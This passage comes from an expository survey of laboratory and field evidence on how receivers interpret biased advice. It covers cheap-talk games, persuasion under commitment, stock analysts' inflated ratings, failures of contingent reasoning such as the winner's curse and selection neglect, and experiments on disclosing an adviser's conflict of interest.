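Wang and colleagues' receivers gained little from that opportunity. With a bias of 2, they averaged 80.6 points. A receiver who ignored every message and always chose 3 would have averaged about 80.9, after losing 52.8 points when the number was 1 or 5, 20 when it was 2 or 4, and nothing when it was 3. The real receivers' actions were correlated with the number, but such actions can still be too high or move too much with each message. The senders averaged 43.3 points, against about 49 if receivers had always chosen 3. Payoffs varied so much from round to round that these gaps could be chance, but there is no sign that anyone gained from the extra honesty. Cai and Wang's receivers also heard more informative messages than theory allows, yet earned about what it predicts.

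With a bias of 1, receivers did benefit from listening. They averaged 86.9 points, six more than they would have earned by always choosing 3. That was less than the 91.4 that theory predicts, and their actions followed the number less closely than predicted, so "overcommunication" describes behavior under the large bias much better than under the small one.

### When trust is the right response

For each message, Wang and colleagues worked out which action would have been the best reply to what their senders actually did. These best replies are the empirical benchmark.

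| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action if she takes it literally | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Bias 1: action in theory | 1 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Bias 1: best reply to actual senders | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Bias 2: action in theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bias 2: best reply to actual senders | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A receiver who hears "2" from a sender with a bias of 1 should believe it. Senders who exaggerate by a point or two seldom say "2" when the number is high, so a low message is good evidence of a low number. She would look naive by the standard of equilibrium theory, in which a 2 carries no more information than a 5. Even with a bias of 2, a receiver should choose a lower action after a 1, 2, 3 or 4 than after a 5.

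The obvious correction, subtracting the bias, works only some of the time. When the bias is 1, subtracting it correctly turns a message of 5 into a 4. But it turns a 4 into a 3, which is only half the correction needed, and a 2 into a 1, when the 2 needed no correction. This is partly because the scale stops at 5, so a sender who adds 1 to every number has to say "5" for both a 4 and a 5. Senders also add different amounts. The best replies to low messages are less certain than the rest, because biased senders said "1" in only 8% of 208 rounds.

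Wang and colleagues classified 17 senders with a level-k model. One told the truth whatever the bias, four exaggerated as though receivers would believe them, and three reasoned one level further. Eight fitted either the equilibrium or the best reply to actual receivers, and one fitted none of these types. A receiver who knew each sender's type could do well, but receivers met a different sender each round and could not tell which type he was.

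How long a receiver can rely on senders' honesty depends on why they are honest. If they feel guilty about lying, they may stay honest as they gain experience. If they find it hard to work out the best lie, they may become less honest with practice. Wang and colleagues tracked the eyes of some senders and found that their pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which fits either explanation. But with a bias of 2, the senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs told bigger lies than the others (an average of 0.88 points, compared with 0.71). If guilt were holding senders back, this group should have told smaller lies. Senders also looked about five times as long at the payoffs for the true number as at those for any other number, so most weren't looking at the game from the position of a receiver, who doesn't know the number.

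Honesty fell slightly over the 45 rounds when there was a bias. It was higher in a second version, where the same two people played together throughout. In that version, the correlation between number and message was about 0.5 even with a bias of 2, and a third of the senders always told the truth. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the experiment in Taiwan and again found overcommunication, but behaviour came closer to equilibrium when there were only three possible numbers. The right amount of trust therefore differs between versions of the same game, and a receiver can't work it out from the payoffs.

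Receivers in other cheap-talk experiments have trusted senders more than the senders deserved. Lizzeri and colleagues describe a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz (1999) in which sellers know the quality of what they are selling. Buyers should therefore refuse to trade, and talk should make no difference. Letting sellers talk led to more trade, partly because buyers believed them. Blume and colleagues (1998) also found gullible receivers when players could develop the meanings of messages themselves.

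Fong and Wang (2023) point out that a receiver who anticipates the exaggeration perfectly can discount the message and still make the best choice. An experimenter has to tell people the sender's policy to find out whether they discount correctly once they know what to expect.

### Receivers who can see the policy

Lizzeri and colleagues ran an experiment on rules and commitment with 384 students at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the ball's colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. This is the prosecutor's problem, with red standing for guilty and a one-third prior probability of guilt.

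The sender first moved two sliders to set how often he would report "red", "blue" or nothing for each colour of ball. The receiver saw these settings, but the sender could secretly revise them once he knew the colour. The public settings determined the message 20%, 80% or 100% of the time, depending on the treatment. Senders could lie in half the treatments, and in the rest they could only tell the truth or report nothing. Each subject played 25 rounds in one treatment and one role, was matched with partners at random, and learned the outcome of each round. The results come from the last ten rounds.

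Suppose a sender publicly sets his sliders to complete honesty but, if he gets the chance to revise, reports "red" whatever the colour. A red ball always produces "red". A blue one does so only when the message comes from the revised settings, so if the public settings bind with probability ρ,

P(red ball | "red") = (1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × (1 − ρ))

| Chance that the public settings bind | Correct belief after "red" | Best guess |
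|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | Red |
| 80% | 0.71 | Red |
| 20% | 0.38 | Blue |

At 20%, even a promise of complete honesty isn't worth acting on. The assumption about revisions is close to what senders did. When they could lie, a Bayesian would have learned almost nothing from the settings they revised in private.

Receivers largely disregarded announced settings that the sender was free to go back on, which required them to think about his incentives and not just his words. Lizzeri and colleagues calculated how likely red was after each message, judging by the public settings alone. With fully binding settings and lying allowed, receivers guessed red 40 percentage points more often when this probability was above one-half than when it was below. With settings that bound only 20% of the time, the difference was 6 points. When senders couldn't lie and sent a blank message, the differences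 were 56 and 14 points.

Receivers did less well when they didn't have to think about the sender's incentives. When settings are fully binding, a receiver knows the sender's policy exactly and only has to apply Bayes' rule. If she applied it correctly, the difference would be 100 points instead of 40 or 56. Some of the mistakes people make about interested senders must therefore come from ordinary trouble with probabilities, which would also affect how they read a medical test.

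The same problem appears when one compares the information senders provided with the information receivers used. Lizzeri and colleagues measured what senders provided as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfect Bayesian would make, and what receivers used as the correlation between the colour and the receiver's actual guess.

| Treatment | Sent, in theory | Sent | Used by receivers |
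|---|---|---|---|
| Lying allowed, settings bind 80% of the time | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Lying allowed, settings always bind | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Lying impossible, settings bind 80% of the time | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Lying impossible, settings always bind | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

By this measure, receivers lost between a third and two-fifths of the information when senders could lie and about a tenth when they couldn't. Much of that difference is probably because messages are easier to interpret when lying is impossible. A receiver who gets a report of "red" or "blue" then knows it is true, and has to calculate only when the report is blank.

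The table omits the treatment nearest to cheap talk, in which lying was allowed and settings bound only 20% of the time, because the messages would not have changed a Bayesian's guess. They did carry a little information. A Bayesian's average belief in red would have been 0.41 when the ball was red and 0.30 when it was blue, whereas theory predicts 0.33 in both cases. Senders can thus be more honest than theory predicts but not honest enough to affect a Bayesian receiver's decision, particularly when she has only two choices.

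### Sceptics, Bayesians and believers

To examine individual receivers, Lizzeri and colleagues ran a simpler treatment with 70 more students. Senders could lie but were always bound by the settings, and the only messages were "red" and "blue". Receivers guessed red only 57% of the time when the evidence made red more likely than not, and 11% of the time when it made blue more likely. The more common error in this treatment was therefore too much caution about guessing red. Some receivers at least occasionally guessed blue even when the evidence for red was conclusive.

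The experimenters then looked for each receiver's cut-off, the belief at which she switched from guessing blue to guessing red. A Bayesian switches at 0.5. A fixed cut-off for each receiver explained every guess for 46% of receivers and more than 80% of guesses for 89% of them, so most people used the probabilities consistently, even if wrongly. About a quarter of receivers had cut-offs within 5 percentage points of a Bayesian's, and a third were within 10. Among the rest, some demanded too much evidence and others too little.

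None of the one-parameter models describes a group like this. A half-cursed receiver would guess red here only if the correct belief that the ball is red were at least two-thirds, so cursedness could explain the sceptics but not the believers, who behave more like people who neglect the base rate, in this case that most of the balls are blue.

The wording of the message also mattered. When the evidence favoured red, receivers guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" and 38% if it was "blue". (A sender can set his sliders so that "blue" is evidence for red, though few would have reason to.) When the evidence favoured blue, they guessed red 21% and 5% of the time, respectively. Some of this difference may arise because the two messages carried evidence of different strength. But Lizzeri and colleagues found that in the main treatments too, "red" had a small effect of its own after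 they controlled for the strength of the evidence. This effect falls outside De Clippel and Zhang's class of errors and suggests that people are slightly credulous even when they can see exactly how often the sender lies.

Receivers could also be cautious because they resent manipulation. A receiver who should believe red with probability 0.6 expects $1.20 from guessing red and $0.80 from guessing blue. By guessing blue, she gives up 40 cents on average and can deny $2 to a sender who tried to manipulate her. Au and Li (2018) built such reciprocity into a persuasion model and tested it. According to Lizzeri and colleagues, senders in Au and Li's experiment chose the receiver's correct belief directly, so receivers didn't have to calculate it, yet behaviour still departed from the standard theory. Difficulty with Bayes' rule is therefore unlikely to be the only reason people resist persuasion.

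In the treatment closest to cheap talk, every receiver whose guesses didn't fit a Bayesian's was too easily convinced. But the right guess in that treatment was nearly always blue, so a receiver who distrusted everything would have looked like a perfect Bayesian. An experiment in which the correct response is to ignore the sender can detect credulity but not excessive distrust. The treatments with binding settings could detect both, because the evidence in them was sometimes good.

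### Senders who ignore their own commitment

If settings always bind, the information sent should be 0.50 whether or not senders can lie. A sender who can't lie could send a blank for every red ball and for half of the blue ones, and a receiver would then learn as much from the blank as from a "red" that might be a lie. But the information sent was 0.34 when senders could lie and 0.77 when they couldn't.

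Lizzeri and colleagues concluded that receivers mostly didn't cause this gap. The measure of information sent is calculated for a Bayesian receiver, so real receivers' mistakes could affect it only if senders adapted to them, for example by avoiding blanks because receivers distrusted them. But receivers responded to blanks in one treatment much as they did to "red" in the other. The experimenters also estimated which settings would have earned senders the most against these particular receivers. Those settings would have produced 0.60 with lying and 0.75 without, a difference only about 35% as large as the gap. They would also have made senders who could lie more informative than in theory, but those senders were actually less informative.

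These estimates show how cautious receivers limit a sender's lying. If receivers were perfect Bayesians, a sender who can lie should report "red" for half of the blue balls. Against the real receivers, an information level of 0.60 corresponds to reporting "red" for about 37% of the blue balls, which makes the correct belief after "red" 0.57. That is far enough above one-half to persuade some of the receivers with higher cut-offs. In another treatment, the experimenters paid receivers only 67 cents for correctly guessing red, so even a Bayesian would need a belief of 0.75 to guess red. Senders became more informative, but by only about a third as much as theory predicts.

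They argue that most of the gap arises because many senders behaved as if their public settings didn't bind them. When these "commitment-blind" senders can lie, they promise to say "red" every time, as they would in cheap talk, and a receiver who sees this learns nothing. When they can't lie, they reveal every red ball, as in the unraveling argument, and the receiver learns nearly everything. The same error therefore makes senders too uninformative when they can lie and too informative when they can't. A general dislike of lying would not produce this pattern, because it would make senders more informative when they could lie.

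The treatments with 80% commitment let the experimenters observe the same people with and without commitment. When lying was possible, 30% of the strategies were to say "red" for every ball both in public and in private, and 46% were close to equilibrium. When lying was impossible, 33% looked commitment-blind and 23% were close to equilibrium. A model that combined these typical strategies with random mistakes by senders and receivers reproduced 70% to 80% of the gap. Because the model took its strategies from the data, it shows that commitment-blindness is large enough to produce the gap but doesn't explain why people are commitment-blind. They may not have understood that the settings bound them, or they may have misjudged how receivers would react.

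Senders seem to behave more as theory predicts when their task is simpler. Lizzeri and colleagues summarise an experiment by Nguyen (2017) in which senders picked from a short list of ready-made policies. Many senders chose the policy that was best given how receivers behaved, and this policy revealed part of the truth. Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov (2019) also made the sender's task very simple and found strategies close to equilibrium on average. Their senders could get more out of receivers by choosing what information to give them than by paying them.

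### Stock recommendations

Share analysts at investment banks publish ratings that any investor can read, and their employers may want business from the companies they rate. Wang and colleagues recount the case of Henry Blodget, an analyst at Merrill Lynch. The bank rated shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), and between 1999 and 2001 Blodget gave no internet company a 4 or a 5. When Merrill Lynch was seeking business from LifeMinders, a marketing firm, he rated the firm's shares 2 for the short term and 1 for the long term. He kept those ratings as the share price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, while disparaging the company in private emails. Regulators later fined him and barred him from the industry for life.

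Investors who knew how analysts behave should have read such ratings as less favourable than they sounded. In *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) used New York Stock Exchange trading records to test whether investors did so. They compared small trades, which mostly come from individuals, with large ones, which mostly come from institutions. For each group, they looked at whether buyers or sellers were more eager to trade after a new rating.

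| Rating | Its literal meaning | Large traders' response | Small traders' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buy | Bought | Bought |
| Buy | Buy | No reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Neither buy nor sell | Sold | No reaction |

Large traders treated each rating as if it were about one step worse than its name, while small traders took the names literally. Analysts tend to inflate their ratings more when their bank has underwritten the company's shares. Large traders discounted these analysts' ratings more heavily than other analysts' ratings, but small traders didn't.

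The large traders' rule resembles subtracting a known exaggeration in the cheap-talk game. It has the same weakness at the top of the scale, because "strong buy" covers both the shares an analyst favours most and those he would honestly rate one step lower. The trades show that large traders corrected in the right direction and that small traders apparently didn't. But trades don't measure how strongly anyone believed a rating, so we can't calculate a correction share for either group.

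Malmendier and Shanthikumar consider the time and money it takes to get information as an alternative explanation to naivety. Someone with a few thousand dollars to invest may not find it worthwhile to check which bank underwrote a company's shares. This could explain why small traders ignored affiliation. It explains less well why they took "hold" at face value, since to discount a "hold" an investor needs to know only that analysts in general rarely say "sell".

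Large traders also have information besides the rating. If an institution's own research had already made it doubtful about a company, a "hold" might be enough to make it sell, and its trades would then reflect more than a discount for the analyst's motives. Small traders have less information of their own, so they can reasonably give a rating more weight than an institution would. That justifies a stronger response to good and bad ratings alike, but not treating "hold" as neutral if analysts use it for shares they would rather not own.

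Trade size only imperfectly separates institutions from individuals, since institutions can split their orders and rich individuals can place large ones. This mixing would tend to make the two groups look more alike, so the real difference may be larger. The cost of the small traders' mistake is harder to estimate. If large traders discount a rating and the price adjusts at once, a small trader who believes an inflated "buy" still pays a price that reflects the discount. Other people's scepticism therefore partly protects her from misreading the analyst, which could not happen in a laboratory game with one sender and one receiver.

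## Why correcting for another person's strategy is hard

An investor who reads an analyst's "hold" as neutral could be making any of four mistakes. She may misunderstand how analysts choose their ratings. She may know how they choose but not work through what this analyst would have written about a better or a worse company. She may overlook that other analysts disliked the company and published nothing. Or she may consider all this and then get the probabilities wrong.

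Her trades could look the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ. Experimenters can rule out the first mistake by replacing the other person with a computer or a deck of cards and telling subjects the exact rule it follows. Much of this work concerns contingent reasoning, which means working out what would follow in each possible case. Niederle and Vespa survey the experiments and treat failures of this reasoning as a newly documented reason why people miss profitable choices.

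### The winner's curse without a seller

Samuelson and Bazerman devised a game in 1985 with the same trap as the auctions for oil leases. A buyer bids for a company whose value to its owner is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100. The company is worth 50% more to the buyer. Only the owner knows what it is worth to him, and he sells if the bid is at least that high.

Suppose the buyer bids 60. The owner sells only if the company is worth 60 or less to him, so the companies she buys are worth 30 to him and 45 to her on average, and she loses an average of 15. Whatever she bids, she gets back only three-quarters of it on average, so she should bid nothing. But people typically bid between 50 and 75. They reason that the average company is worth 50 to the owner and 75 to them, so a price in between benefits both sides. They overlook that the owner will accept only if the company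 is worth no more to him than their bid.

In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, Charness and Levin (2009) removed the owner. Their subjects at the University of California, Santa Barbara, saw 100 cards with values from 0 to 99, which the computer then turned face down and shuffled. Subjects named a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least the card's value, they paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. They had nobody to misjudge, yet the average bid was still between 29 and 39, depending on the instructions and the order of the tasks. Only 8% to 40% of bids were zero.

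Some people may have bid because doing nothing was dull, so Charness and Levin ran another version with values from 20 to 119, where the best bid is 40 and makes a profit on average. Between 83% and 88% of bids were above 40.

They also simplified the problem to need very little arithmetic. In one version, half the cards were worth 20 and half 119, so only those two bids make sense. A bid of 20 gains 10 half the time and otherwise costs nothing. A bid of 119 gains 59.5 or loses 89 with equal probability. People bid 20 only 49% of the time with short instructions and 58% with longer ones.

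Neither cursedness nor level-k reasoning explains these high bids, even if we treat the deck as a seller. A fully cursed bidder thinks that the cards she wins by bidding 20 are worth as much as the average card, so she thinks the low bid is even better than it is. Eyster and Rabin suggest a looser reading of their model, in which people see that higher bids succeed more often but don't think through why.

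To check whether the high bidders simply liked to gamble, Charness and Levin asked 86 other people to choose once among four lotteries with the same payoffs as four of the possible bids. About 80% chose the lottery that matched the lowest bid. A taste for risk might explain about a fifth of choices, but the other high bidders had probably not worked out what they were buying.

### Votes that people see and votes they imagine

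A bidder has to draw her inference before anything has happened. In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) tested whether this is why the inference is hard. The details here are from their 2012 working paper.

A jar holds ten balls, some red and some blue, and a computer draws one. Two computerised voters see the ball, but the subject does not. All three vote "Red" or "Blue", and the subject earns $2 if the majority names the right colour. If the ball is red, both computerised voters vote Red. If it is blue, each votes Blue with a probability that the subject knows.

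She should always vote Blue. If the ball is red, the two computers already form a majority for Red, and her vote can't change the result. Her vote matters only when the computers disagree, which can happen only if the ball is blue. Suppose there are six red balls and four blue ones, and each computer votes Blue half the time when the ball is blue. Over 100 rounds, she would win about 90 by always voting Blue and about 70 by always voting Red, even though most of the balls are red.

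This design requires essentially no calculation, so poor arithmetic can't explain the mistake. Yet 79% of subjects failed without feedback, and 50% failed even with detailed feedback after every round. Hints about when a vote can be decisive didn't remove the mistake.

Other subjects voted after seeing how the computers had voted. Only 22% of them failed to infer from a split vote that the ball was blue. Esponda and Vespa then gave the original version, with the votes hidden, to those who had succeeded, and 79% of them failed. So most subjects who drew the inference when they saw a split vote did not draw it when they had to imagine one.

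A third version suggests that people struggle with more than inferring what others know. The computers voted without seeing the ball, but they never both voted Blue, and the subject won if at least one of the three votes was correct. Voting Blue was again the best choice, because at least one computer always voted Red, but 65% of subjects failed this version.

The gap between 79% and 22% supports Cohen and Li's view that people make most of their mistakes about events that are still hypothetical. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) examined the same difference without voting. A Bayesian's belief after seeing a signal should match what she said she would believe if she saw it. The experiment separates the effect of not having seen the signal yet from the effect of comparing several possible signals at once. In a later version, Aina and colleagues link their results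 partly to people treating hypothetical signals as less informative.

Jin and colleagues' receivers, however, had already seen the blank space when they guessed, and they still corrected only 60% of the way. Seeing the blank left them with some hypothetical reasoning to do, because it ruled out no number for certain and they had to imagine what the sender would have done with each of the five. A split vote, by contrast, rules out a red ball in one step.

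### One company or two

Contingent reasoning involves thinking through several cases without knowing which one is real. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, asked how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing. Their design, described in the working paper *Probabilistic States versus Multiple Certainties*, compares two problems. In the first, the buyer faces one company whose value may be low or high. In the second, there are two companies, one with a low value and one with a high value, and the buyer names one price that goes to each company separately.

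With Charness and Levin's values of 20 and 119, the arithmetic is nearly the same in both problems. With two companies, a price of 20 buys only the cheaper one and gains 10. A price of 119 buys both, gaining 59.5 on the more valuable company and losing 89 on the cheaper one, for a net loss of 29.5. With one company of unknown value, the expected results are half as large, a gain of 5 or a loss of 14.75.

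Buyers did better when nothing was uncertain. According to the online appendix, they offered exactly the low value 54% of the time with two companies, one known to have each value, and 43% of the time with a single company of uncertain value. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues conclude that uncertainty accounts for a substantial part of people's difficulty with contingent reasoning. But certainty didn't eliminate the difficulty, since 17% of offers were still at the high value with two companies.

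### Numbers that never come to mind

People may also fail to correct for another person's strategy because they never think of the missing evidence. In this error, called selection neglect, they treat the evidence that reached them as all the evidence, or as a fair sample of it. Enke (2020) studied it in *What You See Is All There Is* with students in Bonn, who received information from a computerised source.

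The computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and the subject had to estimate their average. She saw one of them and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The source then showed her every remaining number on the side she had guessed. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to reach three. She knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before she could start.

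In one task, a subject who first saw 150 and guessed "above" was then shown 110, 150 and 110. The average of the four visible numbers is 130. But two numbers were missing, and both had to be below 100, or 70 on average. The correct estimate was therefore

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

The average answer was 119.4, a correction share of 0.53. A control group saw the same four numbers, plus a 70 in place of each missing one. This gave them no extra information, but their average answer was 109.8.

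The average correction share over all eight tasks was about 0.5, but few people corrected halfway. Of the 224 subjects in the main experiment and two variants, 150 departed from the Bayesian answers. About a third of those 150 simply averaged the numbers on the screen, and many of the rest were inconsistent from task to task. Among the subjects whose answers followed a stable pattern, 87% either corrected fully or ignored the missing numbers completely. Jin and colleagues' individual estimates split similarly.

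Enke then tested whether people overlooked the missing numbers or thought of them but didn't know how to account for them. Almost 80% could correctly give the average of ten draws that were all above 100 or all below it, so most had the skill they needed. In another treatment, the source randomly chose which numbers to show. Subjects saw four of eight numbers and knew that the other four would average 100. There was no biased selection to correct for, but people ignored the unseen numbers about as often as before.

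Another group saw an on-screen hint to also pay attention to the draws that the source did not show. The average correction share rose from 0.5 to 0.7, and the median from 0.5 to 0.9. The hint gave subjects no new information. It probably worked by bringing the missing draws to mind, though some people still failed to allow for them.

Harder arithmetic had the opposite effect. Some subjects saw numbers such as 150, 104, 148 and 114, while others saw 130 four times. In both groups every missing number was a 70, so the correction was equally easy. But the group with the harder numbers neglected the missing ones more, by 0.2 to 0.3 on the correction-share scale. Like Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers, they seem to have had less attention left for the sender's strategy. A sender could exploit this by making the evidence he shows hard to work through.

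### The part that Bayes' rule plays

Ordinary trouble with probabilities also makes it harder to correct for another person's strategy, as it did for the receivers in Lizzeri and colleagues' study. In Charness and Levin's study, subjects who scored higher on a short test of updating bid better.

Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2015), in *Separating Bayesian Updating from Non-Probabilistic Reasoning*, measured these two abilities separately and found that both helped people avoid the winner's curse. A live Dutch auction, in which the price falls on a clock until someone stops it, also helped. The format gives bidders a hint to consider what it means that nobody else has stopped the clock yet.

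People may also misjudge human senders. Koch and Penczynski separated beliefs from conditional reasoning in auctions and concluded that models need to allow for mistakes in both. Receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment were wrong about how often senders reported 2s and 3s. Experiments with a computerised sender remove such mistaken beliefs by design, so they can't show how large these mistakes are outside the laboratory.

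### Can experience replace reasoning?

One could object that people do badly because the tasks are unfamiliar. Few have ever bid for a face-down card or voted alongside two computers. In familiar settings, people may learn what to do without reasoning it out. For example, a used-car buyer doesn't need Bayes' rule if she has learned to take a fifth off whatever the dealer claims.

Some evidence suggests that feedback and experience help people correct for another person's strategy. Feedback reduced failures in Esponda and Vespa's voting experiment from 79% to 50%, and it nearly eliminated the error in Jin and colleagues' disclosure game. Charness and Levin cite Kagel and Levin's finding that "super-experienced" bidders escape the winner's curse, and Harrison and List's finding that experienced traders showed little of it when bidding in a familiar role. But the same traders often suffered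 from it in an unfamiliar role, which suggests that they had learned a rule for one situation rather than the reasoning behind it.

In other studies, experience helped little or not at all. Charness and Levin's subjects made each kind of bid about 30 times, saw every result, and improved only slightly. Enke gave some people feedback on six tasks before the main eight, and the feedback made no difference, though six tasks is not much practice. In a later commentary on Kagel and Levin's work, Charness writes that the winner's curse persists even among experienced bidders.

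Feedback can be hard to learn from even when it is accurate. A person who bids 60 for the cards from 0 to 99 makes a profit on about a third of her purchases, so a bad policy often looks good. Charness and Levin found that people tended to lower their bids after a loss and raise them after failing to buy. In the version with values from 20 to 119, increases and decreases were equally common, and bids showed no overall trend. In the voting example above, a wrong vote changes the result in only 20 rounds out of 100. Jin and colleagues' receivers, by contrast, saw exactly how far off they had been after every silence.

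Experience can also be a biased sample. In *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), people learned about investments from other investors' outcomes and showed strong selection neglect. The neglect was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because those investors took on only the better projects, which made investing look safer than it was.

### Showing the missing cases

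In each of these experiments, people did better when the experimenters spelled out the cases that they would otherwise have had to imagine or remember.

| Experiment | Original task | Failures | Easier version | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Levin (cards worth 20 or 119) | Bid for a hidden card | 42–51% of bids | Choose among equivalent lotteries | 25% of people |
| Esponda and Vespa | Vote before seeing the computers' votes | 79% of people | Vote after seeing them | 22% of people |
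| Martínez-Marquina and colleagues | One company of unknown value | 57% of offers | Two companies of known value | 46% of offers |
| Enke | Some numbers missing | 67% of people | Averages shown in their place | 20% of people |

(A failure here means any bid or offer other than the low value, a vote that ignores what the computers' votes reveal, or a pattern of estimates that isn't approximately Bayesian.)

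Knowing the rule was not enough, because subjects knew it in both versions of each task. If people misread a sender even when its policy is on the screen, a warning that describes an interested sender's policy will probably leave much of the error in place. Esponda and Vespa's *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* finds that focusing people on the cases where their choice matters also changes their behaviour in several classic problems, including overbidding in auctions.

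The way the missing cases are shown seems to matter. Jin and colleagues' summary of what senders had withheld didn't help, perhaps because receivers still had to turn it into an average themselves. Enke's control group already had a 70 among the numbers they were averaging, so simply averaging them gave the correct answer. A shopper might likewise learn more from a shelf label giving the average fat content of unlabelled dressings than from a notice that makers of fatty dressings tend not to list it. However, whoever prints the label would first need to know that average.

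## Laboratory tests of disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest

Regulators sometimes require a conflict-of-interest disclosure, a statement that the sender gains from a particular choice. In 2000, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission made audit firms reveal what other services they sold to the companies they audited. The receiver learns the sender's motive from such a disclosure, but not his signalling policy. Regulators more rarely tell consumers how much interested senders exaggerate.

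In Crawford and Sobel's model, the client already knows her adviser's bias, so the model doesn't cover what changes when she learns of it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested the effect of disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* and concluded that it can leave receivers worse off. Other experimenters have since disputed how general the result is.

### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in full. The subjects were 147 Carnegie Mellon students, each an adviser or an estimator throughout. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators didn't know the range and saw the jar for only about ten seconds, from three feet away, after receiving a written suggestion from an anonymous adviser. The subjects did this for six jars, which held $18.16 on average.

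An estimator earned $5 if she came within 50 cents of the true value, less if she was further off, and nothing if she was more than $5 off. One group of advisers earned money on the same scale. The other advisers earned more the more her estimate exceeded the true value, up to $5.50 if it was more than $5 too high. For half of the conflicted advisers, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid. The other estimators with conflicted advisers were told nothing about the adviser's pay. Advisers also wrote down a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so the experimenters could compare their suggestions with their beliefs.

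| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error, in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
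| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when their conflict of interest was disclosed. Estimators made larger errors and earned about a fifth less, while advisers earned about a quarter more. The increase in errors is statistically significant, but the changes in earnings narrowly miss the usual threshold.

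Nearly everyone underestimates the value of coins in a jar, so inflated advice pushed estimators' guesses towards the true value. Estimators who knew about the conflict guessed $18.14 on average, only two cents from the correct average. They still lost money because many of their individual guesses were much too high or much too low. Their guesses were off by $6.69 on average, while guessing $18 for every jar would have been off by about $5.47.

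Cain therefore also scored the estimates against what advisers who were paid for accuracy privately thought each jar was worth. By this measure, disclosure increased the average error from $4.52 to $6.20 and cut estimators' earnings from $1.89 to $1.42, while advisers' earnings rose from $2.08 to $2.60. All three differences are significant.

### How much estimators discounted

The group whose advisers were paid for accuracy provides a baseline for measuring how much the other advisers inflated their advice and how much of that inflation estimators removed.

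| Compared with the accuracy group | Conflict undisclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was higher by | $3.68 | $7.68 |
| Estimates were higher by | $2.60 | $3.93 |
| Estimators removed | $1.08 | $3.75 |
| Correction share | 0.29 | 0.49 |

Estimators who knew about the adviser's conflict of interest removed a larger share of the inflation in the advice, but the advice they received was so much more inflated that their estimates were still higher than those of estimators who did not know.

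The correction share of 0.49 probably overstates how much the disclosed group discounted for the adviser's motive. Estimators had also seen the jar, and anyone who relies partly on her own judgment of it will remove some of the inflation without thinking about motives. That may be all the undisclosed group did when it removed 29% of the inflation. If the disclosed group had also removed only 29%, its estimates would have been $5.43 above the baseline instead of $3.93. On that assumption, knowing the motive removed $1.50 of the $5.43, a correction share of about 0.28. Even this figure is uncertain, because the difference in discounting between the two conflicted groups was not significant.

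The same figures suggest that if advisers had not reacted to the disclosure, it would have reduced the inflation in estimators' guesses. Estimators who knew about the conflict guessed $6.02 below the advice they received. If they had subtracted that amount from the undisclosed group's average advice of $20.16, they would have guessed $14.14, almost exactly the accuracy group's $14.21. If they had instead removed 49% of the inflation in that advice, they would have guessed about $16.09.

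### Why a true disclosure can hurt

Suppose a jar holds $16. Without disclosure, the adviser says $19, and the estimator, who is always a little wary, subtracts $1 and guesses $18. She is $2 off and earns $3.50 on the experiment's pay scale. When the adviser must truthfully disclose his conflict of interest, she subtracts $3, which would have fully corrected his earlier exaggeration. But disclosure also leads him to exaggerate more, and he now says $23. She guesses $20, is $4 off and earns $1.50.

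An estimator who foresaw this would subtract $7 and lose nothing. But a change in how an adviser makes recommendations can also destroy information, which foresight can't restore. Suppose an adviser earns commission on fund A, and funds A and B are equally likely to be better for his client. Without disclosure, he recommends A whenever it is better and in 20% of the cases where B is better. A client who follows his advice chooses correctly 90 times out of 100. If disclosure makes the adviser feel free to recommend A in 80% of the cases where B is better, the client chooses correctly only 60 times out of 100. Even a client who knows about this change can't do better. When the adviser recommends A, the probability that A is better is 50/90, or 0.56, so she should still follow his advice.

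Some information was probably lost in the jar experiment too. Advisers' exaggeration varied more with disclosure, and its standard deviation rose from $4.10 to $6.35. An estimator who knew the average exaggeration and subtracted it would still often have been off by several dollars.

### Conflicted advice about house prices

Cain and his co-authors saw two weaknesses in the jar study. Estimators had little information of their own, and because people underestimate the contents of jars, discounting inflated advice often moved their estimates further from the truth. The main study in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, used houses near the Carnegie Mellon campus instead. Cain gives the details in his dissertation.

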